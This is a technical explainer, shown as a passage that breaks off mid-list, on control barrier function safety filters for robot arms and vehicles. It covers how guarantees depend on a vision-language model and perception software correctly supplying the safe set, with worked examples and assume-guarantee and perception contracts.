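# Conditional safety guarantees for robots when a fallible perception model supplies the safe set

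## What does a barrier-function safety filter guarantee?

A safety filter is software that checks a robot's proposed movements before the motors carry them out. The proposals may come from a person with a joystick, a hand-written controller or a neural network. Many times a second, the filter checks the proposed command against a set of constraints and replaces it if it violates them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes two components in such filters, a monitor that evaluates commands and a mechanism that replaces unsafe ones. One widely used design relies on a control barrier function (CBF), which turns a rule to stay out of a region into a limit on how fast the robot may move towards it. A theorem guarantees that a robot that starts outside the region and obeys the limit never enters it.

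Engineers have applied CBFs to cruise control, lane keeping, quadrotors and walking robots, typically with a forbidden region that a person specified in advance. In some recent systems, a learned model helps specify the region instead. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, lists the hazards in the camera image, and other software locates them in space. The theorem applies to whatever region this process produces, but it does not guarantee that the region matches the actual hazards in the room.

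### States, commands and the safe set

The formal treatment starts from a model of how the robot moves. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, an introduction to the subject, use what control theorists call a control-affine system:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, the list of numbers that describes the robot at one moment (such as joint angles, or a position and a speed), and ẋ is its rate of change. The command is u. The function f gives the robot's motion with no command, and g gives the effect of each command on each part of the state. "Affine" means that u enters only multiplied by g, never squared or inside another function. This restriction keeps the filter's arithmetic simple enough to run in real time.

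A robot arm carries a full cup of water in a straight line towards an open laptop, and the cup must stay at least 10 cm from the laptop. The cup's position on that line, p, is measured in metres from where the perception system locates the laptop's edge. The command u is the cup's velocity, negative when the cup moves towards the laptop, so the model of motion is ṗ = u. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a safety filter on a real arm for cases of this kind, with water, a lit candle and a knife near laptops, books and balloons.

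The safe set is the set of states that count as safe. A CBF describes it with a single function h of the state, which is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the cup,

h(p) = p − 0.10

and the safe set is every position with h(p) ≥ 0, that is, every p of 0.10 m or more. The value of h is the margin still left, in metres.

Safety then becomes forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the set stays in it at all later times. Ames and colleagues trace the notion of safety to Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 for the correctness of computer programs, where it means that bad things do not happen. For robots, they call a system "safe with respect to the set C" if C is forward invariant.

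### The barrier condition and the theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed how to make sure that the state of a system without commands never leaves a set. This requires checking only the set's boundary, not predicting the whole future. If h does not decrease at any point where h = 0, no trajectory can cross from inside to outside, and the converse also holds.

Nagumo's condition concerns only the boundary, and a controller built directly on it would do nothing until the last instant and then have to stop the robot dead. Some later methods went to the other extreme and required that h never decrease anywhere in the set. For the cup that would mean that an arm 30 cm from the laptop could hold still or retreat, but could not come one centimetre closer. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, called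 this too restrictive and proposed the condition now in common use:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

The margin h may shrink no faster than α(h), where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h is large and the limit is loose, but the permitted rate of decrease falls to zero as h does. A function h is a control barrier function for a given robot if, at every state, some available command keeps the rate of decrease within this limit. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), a paper on controller synthesis, uses this definition with the simplest choice of α, a constant times h.

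With α(h) = 2h, the cup's condition is u ≥ −2(p − 0.10), since here ḣ = u. At p = 0.30 m the margin is 0.20 m, and the cup may approach at up to 0.40 m/s. The limit falls to 0.10 m/s at p = 0.15 m and to zero at p = 0.10 m.

For a linear α, the proof of invariance is short. If ḣ is always at least −2h, then h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−2t), by a standard result on differential inequalities called the comparison lemma. This exponential approaches zero but never reaches it, so a cup that starts with a positive margin always keeps one. Ames and colleagues give the general theorem, which covers any α of the permitted type, in their 2019 survey. If h is a CBF whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary of C, then any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies the barrier condition everywhere keeps the system in C. Lipschitz continuous means roughly that a small change of state produces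 a proportionately small change of command.

The survey also shows that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient when C is closed and bounded with a regular boundary. If any controller of this kind can keep the robot in C, then h is a CBF on C, so requiring the barrier condition rules out no set that was achievable without it. The condition also drives the state back if noise or a modelling error pushes it slightly outside C. For example, if a knock leaves the cup at p = 0.07 m, then h = −0.03 and the inequality requires a retreat at u ≥ 0.06 m/s.

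The steepness of α sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary. With α(h) = h in place of 2h, the cup at 0.30 m could approach at only 0.20 m/s, and with 4h at 0.80 m/s, but in every case it stops at the same line. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses a VLM to score how strongly a mobile robot should yield to what the camera shows. The score adjusts α, while ordinary geometry fixes h. With a person and a harmless object at identical positions, the robot left the person 0.405 m more room. A wrong score changes how fast the robot approaches the boundary but doesn't move the boundary. In most of the systems this report covers, the model has a larger role because its output determines h itself.

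### The filter as a small optimisation problem

The theorem covers any controller that satisfies the barrier condition, so a designer can keep whatever controller the robot already has and correct it only where necessary. The correction is a quadratic program (QP), an optimisation problem with a squared cost and linear constraints, which the filter solves afresh at each control step:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

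The left side of the constraint is ḣ written in terms of the command u, which appears only linearly because the system is control-affine. The solution is the permitted command closest to the proposal, the nominal command u_nom. If u_nom already satisfies the constraint, the solution is u_nom.

For the cup, the program reduces to taking the larger of u_nom and −2(p − 0.10). Suppose the arm's own controller commands −0.50 m/s throughout. At p = 0.30 m the filter outputs −0.40 m/s, and the cup keeps slowing from there, with a margin of 0.20·e^(−2t). It is at 0.127 m after one second and 0.104 m after two. If the controller had commanded −0.25 m/s instead, the filter would not have changed the command until p = 0.225 m.

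Real filters work in discrete steps. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run their filter 20 times a second and require the margin at each step to be at least (1 − γ) times the margin at the previous step, with γ between 0 and 1. At that rate, the cup's rule corresponds to γ = 0.1, so each step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin.

The example makes two assumptions. The first is that the command directly affects the rate of change of h. This holds when commands are velocities, as in the arm of Brunke and colleagues, where a lower-level controller turns joint velocities into motor action. If u were a force, ḣ would be the cup's present speed, which no force can change instantly, so the constraint would not contain u. Extended versions of the theory handle this case by constraining higher derivatives of h. The second assumption is that the QP has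 a solution. The CBF property guarantees one when there is a single constraint and the actuators are unlimited, but a solution may not exist when there are several constraints or the motors saturate.

### How a model comes to supply h

The QP uses h in the same way whether an engineer specified it from measurements or a perception pipeline generated it. Brunke and colleagues observe that existing filters assume constraints already defined in the robot's state space, which in practice means collision geometry, and that a rule such as "no water above electronics" does not come in this form. In their system, depth cameras yield a labelled cloud of 3D points for each object. A language model then receives questions about each object in turn, and for a cup of water and a laptop it returns the pair "laptop, above". The software copies the laptop's points upward past the top of the workspace, fits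 a smooth closed surface around the resulting column, and defines h to be negative inside the column and positive outside. Other systems use different components. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), for example, a VLM writes rules from camera images, and h is the distance to the edge of the resulting region.

### A wrong boundary and a clean log

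Now suppose the perception system misplaces the laptop, whose real near edge is 8 cm closer to the arm than the depth data indicate. With the same 10 cm clearance, the real danger zone begins at p = 0.18 m instead of 0.10 m. Nothing else changes. The filter still computes h = p − 0.10, the arm's controller still outputs −0.50 m/s, and the cup still starts from 0.30 m.

| Time (s) | Position p (m) | Approach speed (m/s) | h as the filter computes it (m) | Margin to the real boundary (m) |
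|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| 0.46 | 0.180 | 0.16 | 0.080 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.05 | 0.027 | −0.053 |
| 2 | 0.104 | 0.01 | 0.004 | −0.076 |
| limit | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | −0.080 |

The cup enters the real danger zone in under half a second, still moving at 16 cm/s, and settles 8 cm inside it, 2 cm from the actual laptop. Throughout, h never becomes negative and the barrier condition holds at every step. The filter logs no violation because every command was permissible under the constraint in use. The recovery property does not help either. If somebody nudges the cup closer to the laptop, the filter only brings it back to p = 0.10 m.

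If the error went the other way and the real danger zone began at 0.02 m, the arm would stop 8 cm earlier than it needed to. This might spoil the task, but the laptop would stay dry.

If the perception system misses the laptop, or the model does not classify it as a hazard, the laptop has no h and the QP has no constraint for it. The filter then passes the −0.50 m/s command unchanged. From 0.30 m away, the cup reaches the laptop's edge in 0.6 seconds, and the log shows no intervention.

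Brunke and colleagues recorded 40 teleoperated trajectories for each method. Without a filter, the arm violated at least one constraint in 11% to 70% of time steps, depending on the scene and the object held. With the semantic filter, the figure was 0.00% in all eight combinations of scene and object. This is good evidence that the enforcement works on physical hardware, which matters because the theorem assumes an idealised robot. But the violations were counted against constraints that the system itself had generated, so the results are no evidence that those constraints were correct.

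Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, state the condition in the theorem itself. Their system, AEGIS, adds a CBF filter to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that maps images and instructions directly to robot movements. A vision-language model names the most critical obstacle, a detector finds it, and the software fits an ellipsoid around it. The theorem guarantees no collision between the arm's end effector (its hand) and the obstacle, "assuming accurate safety assessment", clean point-cloud data and ellipsoids that fully enclose both bodies. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, compared methods on one group of simulated tasks. AEGIS avoided collisions in 32% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task, compared with 0% to 56% for the same model without a filter. The remaining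 collisions do not refute the theorem. In each one, either a condition must have failed, for example because an ellipsoid was misplaced, or the collision involved something outside the theorem's scope, such as the elbow, which the ellipsoid around the hand does not cover. The reported figures do not separate these causes.

### Safe with respect to what?

Control theorists distinguish two sets. The first contains the states that break no rule at this moment. Ames and colleagues call it the allowable set, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filtering, calls it the constraint set. The second, which both works call the safe set, contains only states from which the robot can keep obeying the rules. Suppose a heavier arm needs 10 cm to stop from 1 m/s. At p = 0.15 m and that speed, it breaks no rule, but it has only 5 cm left and will break one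 shortly. The safe set must therefore lie inside the allowable set, and the survey by Ames and colleagues states this as a formal requirement on h. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) includes the same condition, stating that safety follows from invariance "whenever such a set lies within the constraints".

In the classical setting, the designer knows both the safe set and the allowable set. The allowable set comes from a specification, and the designer can prove before deployment, sometimes by computer, that the safe set lies inside it. This proof isn't possible when a learned model supplies the safe set, because no component of the robot has access to the true safe set, the states that really are safe in the scene. The filter receives only the given safe set, which is built from the model's output. For the misplaced laptop, the given safe set is p ≥ 0.10 m and the true one is p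 ≥ 0.18 m. The cup comes to rest in the strip between these limits, which is inside the given set but outside the true one.

"Safe with respect to the given constraints" thus has a precise and rather narrow meaning. If the robot starts in the given safe set, moves as the motion model predicts, and always executes a command that satisfies the barrier condition, it stays in that set. Concluding that it also stays in the true safe set requires the further premise that the given set lies inside the true one. Solving the QP more carefully cannot establish that premise, and neither can checking the sign of h, because h is computed from the given set alone. If the filter's conditions hold, the cup stays at p ≥ 0.10 m, but the actual gap between the water and the laptop could be 10 cm or 2 cm, depending on where the perception system placed the zero of p.

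## What must be true for the guarantee to reach the real world?

The gap between the given safe set and the true one is one case of the general problem of transferring a proof from a model to a machine. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) write this transfer as an implication. If an abstract model has a proved property, and certain assumptions hold for the pairing of that model with a real machine and its surroundings, then the real machine has the property too. If the assumptions fail, the proof is still correct but applies only to the model.

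A survey of 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 covered the control, verification and run-time protection of software-driven physical systems. Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27% of the total. Mathematical modelling accounted for 53.8% of the assumptions behind the guarantees, while sensing and perception accounted for only 8.5%. The share of perception assumptions was smaller for safety guarantees than for performance or feasibility guarantees, although missed obstacles and outdated detections are known to cause unsafe behaviour. A filter that gets its safe set from a camera and a language model depends heavily on perception assumptions, which this literature most often leaves unstated.

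### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A is what a component needs from its surroundings and G is what it delivers when A holds. The idea comes from research on programs that run concurrently. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, specified each process by a pair of assertions, and Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, proposed contracts as a guideline for writing reliable object-oriented software. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, gave contracts a general mathematical form that also covers physical quantities. By then, car and aircraft makers were buying whole subsystems from suppliers and needed a precise way to divide responsibility. Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018) set out the theory at book length in *Contracts for System Design*.

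In the 2007 version, a component M is the set of runs it can produce, where a run is a complete history of all the variables. M satisfies the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G, or equivalently M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

In words, G holds in every run of M in which A holds. The second form shows that any run in which A is false counts as compliant, whatever happens in it, so the contract gives no protection in those runs. Suppose the cup's filter has the contract "if the laptop is where the perception system places it, the cup stays at least 10 cm away". The run in which the perception system got the laptop's location wrong and the cup stopped 2 cm from the laptop satisfies this contract.

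*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines the probability of satisfying a contract as the probability that A implies G in a run, where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. Runs in which A fails therefore count as satisfying the contract. If A held in only a tenth of all runs, and G failed in half of those, the probability would still be 95%. Readers of such a figure also need to know how often A held.

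One component discharges another's assumption when its guarantee implies that assumption. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software tool of the same name, gives an example with two components in series. The first assumes an input of at most 2 and guarantees that its output is no larger than its input. The second assumes an input of at most 1 and makes the same guarantee. The first component does not discharge the second's assumption, because its output could be 2. The tool therefore computes a contract for the pair that assumes an input of at most 1 and guarantees a final output no larger than the input. Whoever supplies the first input must then meet the part of the second component's assumption that the first did not discharge.

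Benveniste and colleagues give a general formula for combining two components' contracts. The combined contract guarantees G₁ ∩ G₂ and assumes (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), so the surroundings have to satisfy only the assumptions that the components' guarantees don't already cover. If a robot's perception system has no guarantee about where the hazards are, the filter's assumption about them becomes an assumption of the whole robot. The owner then has to make sure it holds, often without knowing it exists.

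Perception and control also depend on each other. The filter needs a correct safe set from the camera, and the camera gives a usable image only while the filter keeps the arm in positions with a clear view. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, worked out when such mutual reliance is sound. In their example, the variables c and d start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other copies c into d. The first guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0 if c is. Together they keep both variables at 0, since neither process can be the first to change its variable. If "always 0" becomes "eventually 1", each process still meets its guarantee, but both variables stay at 0 forever. Mutual reliance works for "always 0" because that property can only fail at a particular instant. Computer scientists call such properties safety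 properties, and mutual reliance is sound for them.

Abadi and Lamport also use a stricter contract than plain implication, in which the component must meet its guarantee through step n + 1 if its surroundings meet the assumption A through step n. Under plain implication, one perception error in the afternoon would void the guarantee even for the morning, because A would be false for the run as a whole. Under the stricter contract, the guarantee still covers everything up to the error.

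### The conditional theorem

Four premises extend the filter's guarantee from the given safe set to the true one. Let time run in control steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let xₖ be the robot's state at step k. The given safe set at that step, Cₖ, contains the states with hₖ(x) ≥ 0, and Sₖ is the true safe set. The filter predicts the next state as F(xₖ, uₖ) and requires hₖ(F(xₖ, uₖ)) ≥ (1 − γ)hₖ(xₖ), the discrete barrier condition that Park and colleagues use. The premises are:

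- Containment: Cₖ lies inside Sₖ at every step.
- Update: if the robot is in Cₖ when the system replaces it with Cₖ₊₁, the robot is in Cₖ₊₁ too.
- Feasibility: at every step, some command satisfies all the constraints at once.
- Model: the real next state is F(xₖ, uₖ), within the limits of the actuators.

If all four hold and the robot starts in C₀, then it is in the true safe set at every step.

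The proof is by induction. The robot starts with h₀(x₀) ≥ 0. Suppose that hₖ(xₖ) ≥ 0 at some step k. By feasibility, the filter finds a command uₖ for which hₖ(F(xₖ, uₖ)) ≥ (1 − γ)hₖ(xₖ) ≥ 0. By the model premise, the robot's actual next state xₖ₊₁ is F(xₖ, uₖ), so it is in Cₖ. By the update premise, it is also in Cₖ₊₁. The robot is therefore in the given safe set at every step, and by containment it is also in the true safe set.

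This version covers the instants when the filter updates, which are 50 milliseconds apart. In continuous time, the invariance theorem of Ames and colleagues covers each interval between updates. An error in the arm's measured position has the same effect as an error in the laptop's estimated position, because h depends only on the distance between the two, so it also falls under containment.

For each premise there is a case in which it alone fails and the robot leaves the true safe set.

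| Premise | What must deliver it | Case in which only this premise fails | What the filter's log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | The vision-language model and the grounding software | The perception system places the laptop 8 cm too far away, and the cup stops 2 cm from the real one | h stays positive |
| Update | The software that replaces one set with the next, and a scene that does not change too fast | Someone slides the laptop 5 cm towards a cup held 12 cm away, and the perception system follows correctly at once | h jumps from 0.02 to −0.03 |
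| Feasibility | The software that combines the constraints, and actuators with enough authority | A fixed-wing drone enters a narrowing gap between a real no-fly zone and a second zone drawn too large; no turn satisfies both constraints, and the unfiltered command takes it into the real zone | The solver finds no solution |
| Model | The motors and low-level controller, and the engineer who wrote the equations | The arm drifts towards the laptop at 5 cm/s on top of every command, and the cup settles 7.5 cm away | h falls to −0.025 |

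The last column shows that the filter's own data reveal a failure of the update, feasibility or model premise, so an engineer can program an alarm or a stop. When containment fails, as with the misplaced laptop, those data look normal, and only information from outside the filter, such as a second sensor, a person or a later, better image, can reveal the failure.

The premises also differ in how much an engineer can settle before deployment. Control engineers have traditionally dealt with the model premise, and tests on the robot can support it. Feasibility holds automatically for the velocity-controlled cup among fixed hazards, because a command of zero leaves every h unchanged and satisfies every constraint. It may not hold for machines that cannot stop on command. Software alone cannot guarantee the update premise, since a person can push a laptop faster than an arm can retreat.

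The four premises are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary. For instance, containment only matters at states the robot visits. If the perception system misplaces a laptop behind an arm that never turns round, the error causes no harm. A record without accidents is therefore weak evidence that the supplied safe sets were correct.

### Perception contracts

Containment is an assumption about a neural network's output, and nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a correct output is. Perception contracts are the main attempt to get round this. A perception contract is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable readings. It must meet two conditions:

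- Conformance: in every relevant state and environment, the actual perception module's reading falls inside M(x).
- Correctness: the controller keeps the system safe whichever reading in M(x) it receives.

The system is safe if the controller is safe for every reading in M(x), the set of readings the model allows in state x (correctness), and the real perception module produces only readings in that set (conformance). Enlarging M(x) makes conformance easier to meet but correctness harder. If M(x) contains every possible reading, any module conforms, but no controller can be safe with it. If M(x) contains only the exact truth, a good controller is safe, but no real module conforms. Engineers can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and the equations of motion, but they have to estimate conformance from data.

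*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) built such a map for a simulated electric vehicle that keeps to its lane. A network, LaneNet, finds the lane markings, and the software uses them to calculate the vehicle's distance from the lane's centre and the difference in heading. The researchers divided the vehicle's possible positions and headings into 40, 80 or 160 cells and collected at least 300 simulated images for each cell. Linear regression on these images gave the typical reading for each true position, including any systematic bias. They used this reading as the centre of a ball of acceptable readings.

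The researchers set the radius of the ball with a solver rather than data. The solver searched for the nearest reading that would make the controller steer so that the tracking error grew at the next step, and they set the radius just below that distance. Readings inside the ball therefore could not make the error grow, and a program checker confirmed this for the controller's actual code. They then measured how often LaneNet's readings on test images fell inside the balls. With the finest division into cells, the share exceeded 90% in several of them. It was close to zero for a vehicle already near the centre of its lane, where almost any misreading makes the error grow slightly. Hsieh and colleagues consider this failure mostly harmless, because a centred vehicle is in little danger. They also warn against treating the share as the probability that the system is safe, because it depends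 on how they sampled positions and lighting, and real roads may have a different mixture.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, worked in the opposite order for an aircraft that lands by camera. The simulated approach starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point, and the aircraft must stay within a series of shrinking boxes. Their algorithm first fits M to the data so that a chosen share of readings, here 90%, falls inside. It then computes every position the aircraft could reach with such readings. If some positions lie outside the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions more finely, removes the lighting conditions with the worst readings, and tries again. Under a statistical bound, about 34,000 samples are enough to be 99.9% confident that the true share is at most one percentage point below the measured one.

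After 12 rounds, the algorithm had produced a contract with 92.4% measured conformance and a map of acceptable lighting. Some of the results were unexpected. In one region the general light was near its ideal level, but glare from a low sun hid the runway markings. In another the general light was dim, but the sun made up for it. All 30 test landings inside the accepted conditions stayed within the boxes, while 8 of 10 landings outside them did not. An operator can therefore also use this contract to decide when not to use the system.

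However, the theorem behind the method requires every reading to conform, so it does not strictly cover a landing with even one non-conforming reading. On the 30 test landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 readings conformed, which leaves an average of about 14 per landing that did not. One landing left the region that the algorithm had computed as reachable, though it stayed within the boxes. The landings still succeeded, probably because an aircraft's momentum smooths over brief errors. For a drone that flew through gates in the same study, the target was only 70%. Most of the support for the safety of both systems comes from the simulations, not the proof.

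Li and colleagues can build the contract from a crude overestimate of the states the system can reach, and the contract then yields a much tighter result. This addresses another apparent weakness of the theorem, which is that building the contract requires knowing the reachable states, and these are partly what the contract is meant to help prove.

### From what the system needs to what perception must deliver

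The contracts for lane keeping and landing start with an existing perception module. A designer may instead need requirements for a module that has not been built yet. Pacti derives these with an operation called the quotient, which takes a contract for the whole system and contracts for the existing parts. It returns the least demanding contract for the missing part that still lets the whole system meet its contract. Suppose a system must turn an input i of at most 1 into an output of at most 2i + 1, and an existing first stage guarantees an intermediate value o of at most 2i. The quotient requires a second stage that accepts any o up to 2 and returns at most o + 1.

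Incer and colleagues applied the quotient to a self-driving car that approaches a crosswalk, where the detector must distinguish a pedestrian, some other object and an empty road. For a distance d between 1 and 10, the system contract requires the car to meet its pedestrian rule with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d). The controller's contract, which they derived by model checking, gives a probability of at least 1.58·TP − 0.622, where TP is the rate at which the detector recognises pedestrians. The controller satisfies the system contract if

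1.58·TP − 0.622 ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1d), that is, TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

The controller's contract also assumes that TP is at least 0.6. The detector must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and about 71% at a distance of 5. A test team can check these figures without knowing anything about the controller.

The result depends entirely on the system contract. The detector's task gets easier with distance because the system contract gets weaker, requiring a probability of 89% at a distance of 1, 50% at 5 and zero at 10. These numbers illustrate the method and would not suit a real car. The quotient translates a safety target for the system into one for the detector, but people still have to choose the system's target.

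The calculation is simpler for the cup. The system must keep the water 10 cm from the real laptop, and the filter keeps it at a clearance c from the perceived one, so the perception system must not place the laptop's edge more than c − 10 cm too far away. With c = 10 cm, as in the earlier example, any error in that direction breaks the contract.

### Correcting perception while the robot runs

A perception contract starts from the true state, which a running robot does not know. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) reverses the map by training a neural network to take a reading and return an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. The training penalises volume as well as misses, because an ellipsoid the size of the room would never miss. On test data, the ellipsoid missed the true position less than 0.2% of the time. A small quadcopter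 that could only estimate the position of its landing pad by camera landed safely with the ellipsoids and failed to do so without them. Such a set gives a safety filter the containment it needs, since the filter can keep clear of every place where the hazard might be. The statistical bound on misses holds only for data from the same distribution as the training set.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, found a similar reversal with adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another while keeping to its lane. They combined three road shapes, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them deliberately severe, into 54 scenarios in a driving simulator. With perfect information about the road, the car finished all 54 safely. With readings from LaneNet and the object detector YOLO, it finished only the nine with clear skies. In the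 other 45, it hit the car in front or left its lane.

The researchers then added a correction between perception and control. For each reading, a neural network that represents its own uncertainty produces a set of states the car might be in. The software picks the riskiest state in the set, such as the one with the shortest distance to the car ahead, and the controller acts as if the car were in that state. With this correction, the car safely finished 33 of the 45 scenarios it had failed before, or 73%, and took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect information.

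The paper's theorem guarantees safety in every scenario where the true state is always in the set. According to the simulation logs, this condition failed in all 12 of the remaining scenarios. These failures are consistent with the theorem, but the software had no way to know at the time that the true state was outside the set. On held-out data, the sets contained the true state for 91.2% of single readings, which is weak evidence about whole journeys. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, and another controller had none on the same roads and in the same weather. Either some controllers tolerate bad readings better, or they take the car to places where bad readings are rarer. In both cases, the perception module's conformance rate alone does not determine how safe the whole system is.

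### Distances and judgements

These studies all concern quantities such as distance, angle or position. The systems in this report also rely on judgements, such as whether a cup near a laptop is dangerous, and contracts of this kind fit judgements much less well.

To measure conformance, a researcher must compare the reading with the true value. A simulator or a motion-capture system supplies the true distance to a landing pad, but no instrument measures whether a scene is dangerous. That depends on details such as whether a cup is full, whether a laptop is switched on and what the owner cares about, and two careful people may disagree about it.

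A designer can compensate for a small distance error with a little extra clearance. This does not work for a wrong judgement about what is hazardous, because if the model has not classed a laptop as a hazard, there is no boundary around it to move outwards.

The method of Miao and colleagues requires states to be ordered by risk, so that any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. For the car ahead, shorter distances are riskier, and braking is safe at all of them. When the uncertainty is about meaning, the possible states often can't be ordered this way. If the robot does not know whether the laptop or a nearby candle is the danger, moving the cup away from one may bring it closer to the other, so no single worst case covers both.

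A deeper difficulty with the correctness condition is that it needs a standard independent of the perception model. Hsieh and colleagues point out that a lane is hard to define in pixels, but the requirement to stay in it is easy to state. Their method depends on this, because the proof uses the requirement as a fixed standard that doesn't come from the network. When a vision-language model decides what counts as dangerous, it supplies the requirement as well as the interpretation of the scene, so a proof has no separate standard to check them against.

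The crosswalk example is a partial reply. Whether an object is a pedestrian is a classification, and Pacti handles it through the rate of correct answers. This works because the engineers fixed three classes in advance, collected labelled examples of each and accepted a probability instead of a certainty. But people usually put a vision-language model on a robot because nobody can list the hazards in advance. A contract with recognition rates is realistic for a fixed list of hazards in a known kitchen, but for an unfamiliar home it would need a test set that represents hazards nobody has thought of.

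One system can produce both kinds of output. For Brunke and colleagues' robot arm, a researcher can check the laptop's position with a tape measure and write a perception contract for it. The rule that water must not be above the laptop needs a different kind of evidence.

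## Did the model choose the wrong rule, or put the right rule in the wrong place?

Water can end up over the laptop in three ways even if the filter enforces every constraint it receives. The language model may fail to list water above a laptop as a danger. It may list the danger correctly while the perception system misses the laptop or places it 8 cm too far away. Or the rule and the laptop's position may both be right, but the forbidden region may cover the keyboard and not the raised screen.

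Each of these errors breaks the containment premise, but at a different point in the construction of the safe set. Systems of this kind build the forbidden region as a union:

R₁(o₁) ∪ R₂(o₂) ∪ … ∪ Rₙ(oₙ)

Here oᵢ is the measured position and extent of a hazardous object, and Rᵢ is an operation, such as "everything above it", that turns the object into a region. The specification is the list of these pairs, and it is valid if it includes every real danger in the scene. Perception accuracy is separate and depends on whether the measured oᵢ match the real objects. The shape of each region depends on how an engineer programmed Rᵢ, usually long before the robot saw the scene. Better cameras and detectors improve the oᵢ but do not add a missing pair to the list.

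### Three types of constraint from one scene

Brunke and colleagues start with 50 to 200 colour and depth images of a scene in which nothing moves except what the robot carries. Software cuts the objects out of each image, merges the views into one point cloud per object and labels each object with the best-matching category from ScanNet200, a dataset of indoor scenes. The language model judges what is dangerous from these labels, the held object and a short description of the scene. It does not see the images, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong rule. If the software labelled a tablet computer as a tray, the model would be asked about holding water above a tray, and "safe" would be a reasonable answer.

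The answers produce three types of constraint, which the filter enforces with different strength. Spatial constraints forbid the held object from being above, under or around something, with 12 such relations. Each becomes a barrier function h, so the invariance theorem applies to it. Behavioural constraints call for caution near an object and make α less steep. In one demonstration the researchers replaced α(h) = h² with h²/4, which cut the permitted approach speed to a quarter at every distance.

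Pose constraints, such as keeping a cup upright, are weaker. The researchers implemented them as a penalty on rotation in the quadratic program's objective, because a strict constraint would have left the program without a solution more often. The theorem therefore does not cover spills caused by tilting. With the penalty active, the median rotation speed of the robot's hand fell by 75%, which makes a spill less likely but does not rule one out.

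### Testing the rules apart from the robot

To test the language model, Brunke and colleagues wrote a reference list of more than 50 constraints, covering all three types and including objects and scenes that the robot never encountered. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is old by current standards. They compared one prompt that asked for all constraints at once with a series of prompts that each asked about a single pair.

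| Prompting | Precision | Recall | Missed, per 100 real constraints | Unwanted, per 100 real constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for everything | 29% | 78% | 22 | about 190 |
| One prompt per pair | 60% | 99% | 1 | about 66 |

Recall is the share of the reference constraints that the model found, and precision is the share of its constraints that were on the reference list. The last two columns follow from these figures. Containment depends on recall, since a missed constraint leaves dangerous states in the given safe set, while an unwanted one only shrinks it.

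The 99% is encouraging, but it rests on a small list, and the researchers adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data. A model that misses 5% of constraints has a more than one-in-four chance of missing at most one in a test of 50. On the robot, the researchers asked each spatial question several times and took the majority answer. This removes occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help if the model consistently judges a dangerous combination safe.

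The robot experiments did not test whether the rules were correct, because the software counted only violations of the system's own constraints. If the system left out a constraint it needed, the software could not count violations of it, so the omission could only help the score.

When the robot held a cup of water among balloons and paper towels, a purely geometric filter, which has no information about water, also broke constraints in 0.00% of time steps. The same was true with a dry sponge and with an empty hand, but in the other five combinations of scene and held object it broke constraints in 31% to 65% of time steps. The filter probably scored 0.00% with the water because the model had set no spatial rule for water in that scene. Leaving the rule out may be sensible, because a wet paper towel is a small loss, but the score would be the same if it was a mistake.

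Two other experiments have the same limitation. In a real kitchen, the filter stopped learned controllers from putting a metal cup into a microwave and a pressurised can onto a stove. In a user study, people who moved bottles by remote control completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter and 120 without it. Constraints were violated 5% of the time without the filter and never with it.

### CORE and the causes of its failures

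Ravichandran and colleagues did separate the causes of failure. Their system, CORE, steers a mobile robot through places it has no map of. A vision-language model receives the camera image and general instructions, and returns a list of predicates, each of which combines an object or surface with one of four spatial operators:

- ON marks a surface as fit or unfit for driving, such as a floor or a lawn.
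- NEAR marks a solid object that the robot could hit.
- AROUND marks the surroundings of something, such as a wet floor sign or a person.
- BETWEEN marks the space enclosed by a row of objects, such as traffic cones.

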